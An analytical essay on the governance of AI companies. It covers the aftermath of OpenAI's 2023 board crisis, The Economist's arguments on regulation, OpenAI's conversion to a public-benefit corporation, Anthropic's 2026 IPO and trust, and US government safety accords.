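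In April 2026 a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described memos that Sutskever and Dario Amodei had compiled at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei had left almost three years before the firing, so his complaints suggest that distrust of Altman did not start with Murati. But he runs Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. Sutskever has a rival company too, but his financial interests are mixed, since he still had a stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers.

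Altman rejected the accusations and told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Under cross-examination he acknowledged that he had heard business associates call him a liar. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had always been honest with him, and Taylor said that Altman had volunteered information about possible conflicts of interest, according to EM360Tech. Both accounts may be true without contradicting the former directors, because neither Achiam nor Taylor was on the board that Altman allegedly misled.

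The court dismissed Musk's claims without deciding who was telling the truth. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that on May 18th 2026, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. The jurors did not rule on the merits of his case, and his lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

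The testimony also shows how a loss of trust could become a worry about safety. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Sutskever's memo described what appears to be the same incident, involving a model called GPT-4 Turbo, but he never asked the lawyer concerned and did not know whether the safety board had reviewed the model. McCauley testified that the directors had doubted their ability to oversee the commercial arm just as the stakes for AI safety were rising. On this account, the directors could worry about safety without thinking any particular product dangerous, if they doubted that Altman would tell them when one was.

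Some of Sutskever's testimony fits the doomer-boomer explanation better. He recalled that on the weekend after the firing the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He opposed it, but recalled that Toner was the most supportive director and that none of the others were against it. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. If his memory is right, the independent directors were willing to hand OpenAI to a company that The Economist had placed among the doomers. That suggests whom they trusted to run it next, but it is weak evidence of why they had sacked Altman, and Sutskever had pressed for the firing but opposed the merger.

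## What The Economist concluded about governing AI companies

OpenAI's board had the legal power to sack Altman but could not make the decision last. The Economist drew its conclusions about governing AI companies from that failure, first in its article on OpenAI's governance and then, more broadly, in its leader.

### The structure that "seems unworkable"

OpenAI's founders pledged $1bn to the non-profit in 2015, but OpenAI says only about $130m of it arrived, so the for-profit subsidiary had to raise the money it still needed. In *Inside OpenAI's weird governance structure*, The Economist described unusual terms for investors:

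- OpenAI capped their profits at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap went to the non-profit. Under a later rule change, the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025.
- The company could reinvest all its profits until it had built AGI, which meant that investors might wait a long time for any return.
- AGI itself was not meant to make money. Microsoft's licence, for example, covered only "pre-AGI" technology.
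- The non-profit's board decided whether and when OpenAI had reached AGI.

The profit cap was generous. An investor who put in $10m could make $1bn before the non-profit received anything, and a cap that grows by 20% a year doubles in about four years. The board's power over AGI was a much tighter restriction, because four of the six directors could in principle cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable technology by declaring that AGI had arrived.

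These terms and the board's independence were supposed to let OpenAI resist investors who cared more about quick profits than about safe AGI. After Altman's return, The Economist judged that the arrangement "now seems unworkable", and quoted an AI investor who said it "defies corporate physics". It also warned that new directors would not solve the problem, because they would have "the same unchecked powers" as the old ones. It expected the structure to need "shoring up" sooner or later, and OpenAI replaced it almost two years later.

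"Unworkable" is a fair description of that week, though the legal design worked as intended, and no investor overruled the directors. The directors gave way because almost all of OpenAI's employees were threatening to leave, and the bylaws offered no protection against that.

The Economist compared OpenAI with Anthropic, which had combined a public-benefit corporation with a "long-term benefit trust". The trust, a separate body, could elect new directors to a board that would gradually expand. The Economist called OpenAI "an outlier" but did not say whether it thought Anthropic's structure would work better.

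### The leader's argument

The Economist began its leader, *The fallout from the weirdness at OpenAI*, by pointing to the "sheer power" of AI talent. Microsoft and other companies were ready to hire anyone who left, which gave Altman and his programmers "huge bargaining power" and "fatally undermined" the board. The Economist therefore concluded that the non-profit's control was an "illusion".

The Economist also argued that even if the directors had humanity's interests at heart, firing Altman risked driving investors and employees to another company that would "charge ahead with the technology regardless". A board that tries to slow its own company down may achieve nothing if the same people continue the work elsewhere.

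The Economist also questioned the directors' right to decide, an objection that would have applied even if the board had won. It wrote that it was not clear what qualified "a handful of private citizens" to represent everyone else on Earth.

The Economist concluded that the chief lesson was "the folly of solely relying on corporate structures to police technology". It argued that no single organisation could be trusted to advance AI, attract money and talent, assess the dangers and keep humanity safe, because those aims conflict. It wanted OpenAI to overhaul its structure. It also wanted the American government, which it said had "a much more convincing claim to represent the common interest", to set limits for all AI companies.

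By writing "solely", The Economist allowed that boards could still be of some use. It did not say what an overhauled OpenAI would look like, which rules the government should write or who would enforce them.

The Economist's point about competition is the best argument for regulation, because a rule that covers every American lab still applies to a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Microsoft. But the events of November 2023 support that point less strongly than The Economist suggested. *OpenAI v CloseAI*, its longer Business article, cited Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, who thought that recreating OpenAI inside Microsoft would have slowed the technology's progress in the short term. A director who wanted more caution might have seen that delay as a benefit.

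### Two objections

In its leader, The Economist moved too quickly from the failure of these directors to the claim that the task would be "beyond" anyone at OpenAI. One failed board is not much evidence about boards in general. The Economist also did not consider that more employees might have stayed if the directors had investigated Altman fully before firing him and then explained their decision.

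The Economist's other two points would apply even to a competent board, though. Such a board would still govern only one company, and its members would still be private citizens whom the public did not choose.

Powerful employees do not always side with their bosses. They can restrain an incautious executive as well as defeat a cautious board. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, reported on an internal dispute in which staff prevailed over Greg Brockman, the company's president.

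The political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas accepted the leader's complaint about legitimacy but rejected its remedy. In *We need to democratize AI*, written within days of Altman's return, they argued that the old board was "so easily steamrolled" partly because it lacked the authority to issue binding orders. They traced this to a lack of accountability. In their view, people with power over others should at least give reasons for their decisions, and the directors had given employees and the public almost none.

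The Economist proposed making AI companies accountable through citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, study a question and deliberate on it. It did not want to leave governing the companies to the state, whose "sluggish bureaucracy" it expected to lag behind the technology.

Their demand for reasons is convincing, and the board could have met it without changing its structure. It is harder to see how an assembly would have saved the decision to fire Altman. OpenAI's employees had a popular boss, an imminent chance to sell shares and an offer of jobs at Microsoft, none of which depended on how the directors were chosen. An assembly attached to one company would also do nothing about its competitors. But Landemore and Tasioulas had good reason to doubt that governments would keep up, as the events of 2026 showed.

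### OpenAI's new structure

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed an overhaul that would have left its non-profit as a minority shareholder running charitable projects. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who police charities in their states, obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object to a revised plan. OpenAI finished converting its business into a public-benefit corporation (PBC) on October 28th 2025.

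Two critics of the original plan analysed the result: the campaign group behind Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), and Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer and co-author of that statement, in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview. They identified these main changes:

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit's control | Full control of the business | Appoints the PBC's directors and has approval rights over safety and security |
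| Conflicts between profit and mission | Mission comes first | Mission comes first on safety and security only |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped |
| AGI | Reserved for the non-profit to govern | The PBC can sell it, and Microsoft's rights run to 2032 |
| Non-profit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | 26%, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |

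OpenAI is now a more ordinary company in most respects other than safety. A committee of the non-profit's board can require safety changes, including "halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow a launch. The committee's powers are narrower than the old board's, but they rest on agreements that the attorneys general can enforce in court.

It is less certain that the committee will use them. In November 2025 it had four part-time members, including Adam D'Angelo from the old board. Whitmer thought they were quite a good team but said that leaving the work to four volunteers without staff would be "a big failure mode". All but one of the non-profit's directors also sat on the PBC's board, so those directors were supervising themselves. Not For Private Gain added that the right to extra shares gives the non-profit a financial reason to favour speed.

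OpenAI has since taken a step to reduce the overlap between its non-profit and commercial boards. Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, joined the non-profit's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board only as a non-voting observer, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Under OpenAI's internal rules, Altman or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee intervenes. On September 28th 2026 the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The halt is evidence that OpenAI will stop a launch, but not that the committee would overrule Altman if he wanted to go ahead.

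The leader had called for both a new structure and government action, and OpenAI's strongest internal check came from public officials. They relied on charity law, but could do so only because OpenAI had started as a charity, so the same method would not work on Google or Meta.

### AI companies on the stock market

In January 2026 The Economist's Schumpeter column, *Don't be fooled. AI bosses are regular capitalists* (2026), argued that such structures would matter less and less. It described the obligations in the charters of OpenAI and Anthropic as vague, and gave four reasons why their leaders increasingly behaved like the heads of any other company: they wanted to be rich, they faced fierce competition, they needed investors' money, and other bosses who had claimed a higher purpose had fared badly. The columnist expected flotations to strengthen the pressure for profit, and suggested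 that executives would struggle to explain to shareholders why they had sacrificed earnings "for the good of the species".

The evidence for the first reason was thin. It came mainly from extracts that Musk's lawyers chose from Brockman's 2017 diary, in which he wondered what would take him to $1bn. The argument about capital is stronger, because even a sincere idealist who needs tens of billions of dollars must offer investors a return.

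Yet the columnist went too far in writing that high-minded commitments were "destined to become window dressing". In April 2026 Anthropic let only about 50 big firms use Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. The Economist's *America wakes up to AI's dangerous power* (2026), a leader published on April 16th, called this decision wise. It also noted that limiting a model to premium users lets its maker charge more and save scarce computing power, so the episode does not prove that Anthropic put safety ahead of profit. The columnist's other suggestion, that AI might turn out to be a "normal technology", looked much less plausible after Mythos.

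Gill Whitehead, a former head of online safety at Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, worried about the opposite problem in The Economist's guest column, By Invitation: that shareholders would have too little power. Whitehead (2026), in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, warned that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, which were all planning to float, had written their own rules and departed from the usual defences against "unfettered control by an individual", such as effective board oversight and succession plans.

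Anthropic was the first of the two AI labs that had adopted PBC status to test these predictions, when its shares began trading on November 19th 2026. The company and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127bn shares at $83 each, for about $93.5bn, according to Anthropic (2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reported that this was the biggest public stock offering ever.

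The trust that The Economist had mentioned in 2023 can now appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its five trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors, so outside shareholders control neither group of seats. This fits Whitehead's warning about concentrated control better than Schumpeter's expectation of market discipline, although the trust is also a check on the founders. Investors can still exert pressure by selling their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and pay its staff.

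Three features of the design limit how much the trust can be expected to do:

- The founders helped to choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character.
- Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" normally have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must both approve it only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' AI already poses, as Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explained.
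- Outside shareholders who want to enforce the trust's terms need at least 10% of the relevant votes, held for a year and throughout any lawsuit.

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status adds some protection, mainly by giving directors more freedom. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a PBC could also have weighed the public interest. But no PBC of Anthropic's size had gone public before, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the "real test" would come when public benefit became costly. Both spoke to the Associated Press for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), which ABC News carried.

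Anthropic's directors do not simply choose one another, which fixes one flaw in OpenAI's old design. The other complaints in The Economist's editorial still apply. Anthropic's five trustees are still a handful of private citizens, and its employees could leave for a competitor, as OpenAI's threatened to do.

### The government's turn

Events since then have supported The Economist's doubts about companies more than its confidence in government. When it published the leader, President Biden's executive order on AI was about three weeks old. Donald Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025, and his administration largely left the companies alone until Mythos appeared.

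In its April 2026 leader, The Economist again asked whether "a handful of men" should control such a powerful technology, and declared laissez-faire no longer tenable. But it was much warier of government intervention than in 2023, when it had treated the government as the natural representative of the common interest. It considered a scheme in which industry-led bodies would test and certify models before their makers could sell them widely, but worried that established companies would gain influence and lobby for favours. It also called Trump's administration the "most openly corrupt" of America's modern political era, which raised the question of whether this government would act in the common interest.

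The newspaper had more reason for doubt over the next few months. In mid-June the administration put export controls on Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, and Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by blocking the model for everyone. The administration also appeared to compel OpenAI to limit access to its Sol model. On June 30th the Commerce Department abruptly lifted the restrictions on Fable after Anthropic adjusted its protections. In early July, The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* called these efforts "a mess" and said the government seemed to "make up rules on the fly".

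The Economist still wanted regulation, and was now more specific. It argued that elected leaders should decide how much risk to tolerate and then "stand back", leaving industry bodies under government oversight to evaluate the models, as happens in finance and electric power. This improves on the 2023 leader's proposal because it separates the political choice from the technical one. It also gives the labs a large part in policing themselves, since they have much of the expertise. The danger of lobbying that The Economist had identified in April would remain.

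The White House chose a looser arrangement. In August it was drafting a voluntary process for vetting models before release, and Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that it had no plans to publish the details. Landemore and Tasioulas had criticised OpenAI's directors for not explaining themselves to the public, and the same criticism applies to a government that vets AI by unpublished rules.

On September 29th Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to adopt internal controls, hire independent auditors and set up board committees to read the auditors' reports. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce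 it in court. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing some of these things or had previously promised to.

Independent audits would improve on what OpenAI had in 2023, when outsiders knew almost nothing about its safety procedures. But a board committee is still a corporate structure, and the accord leaves the companies to police themselves, which is close to what The Economist had called folly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored companies' public conduct against eight earlier commitments, made in 2023. OpenAI came top with 83%, and scores varied widely between companies. The September accord contains little of the government regulation that Toner and McCauley had called for in 2024. Its signatories wrote only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law "over time".
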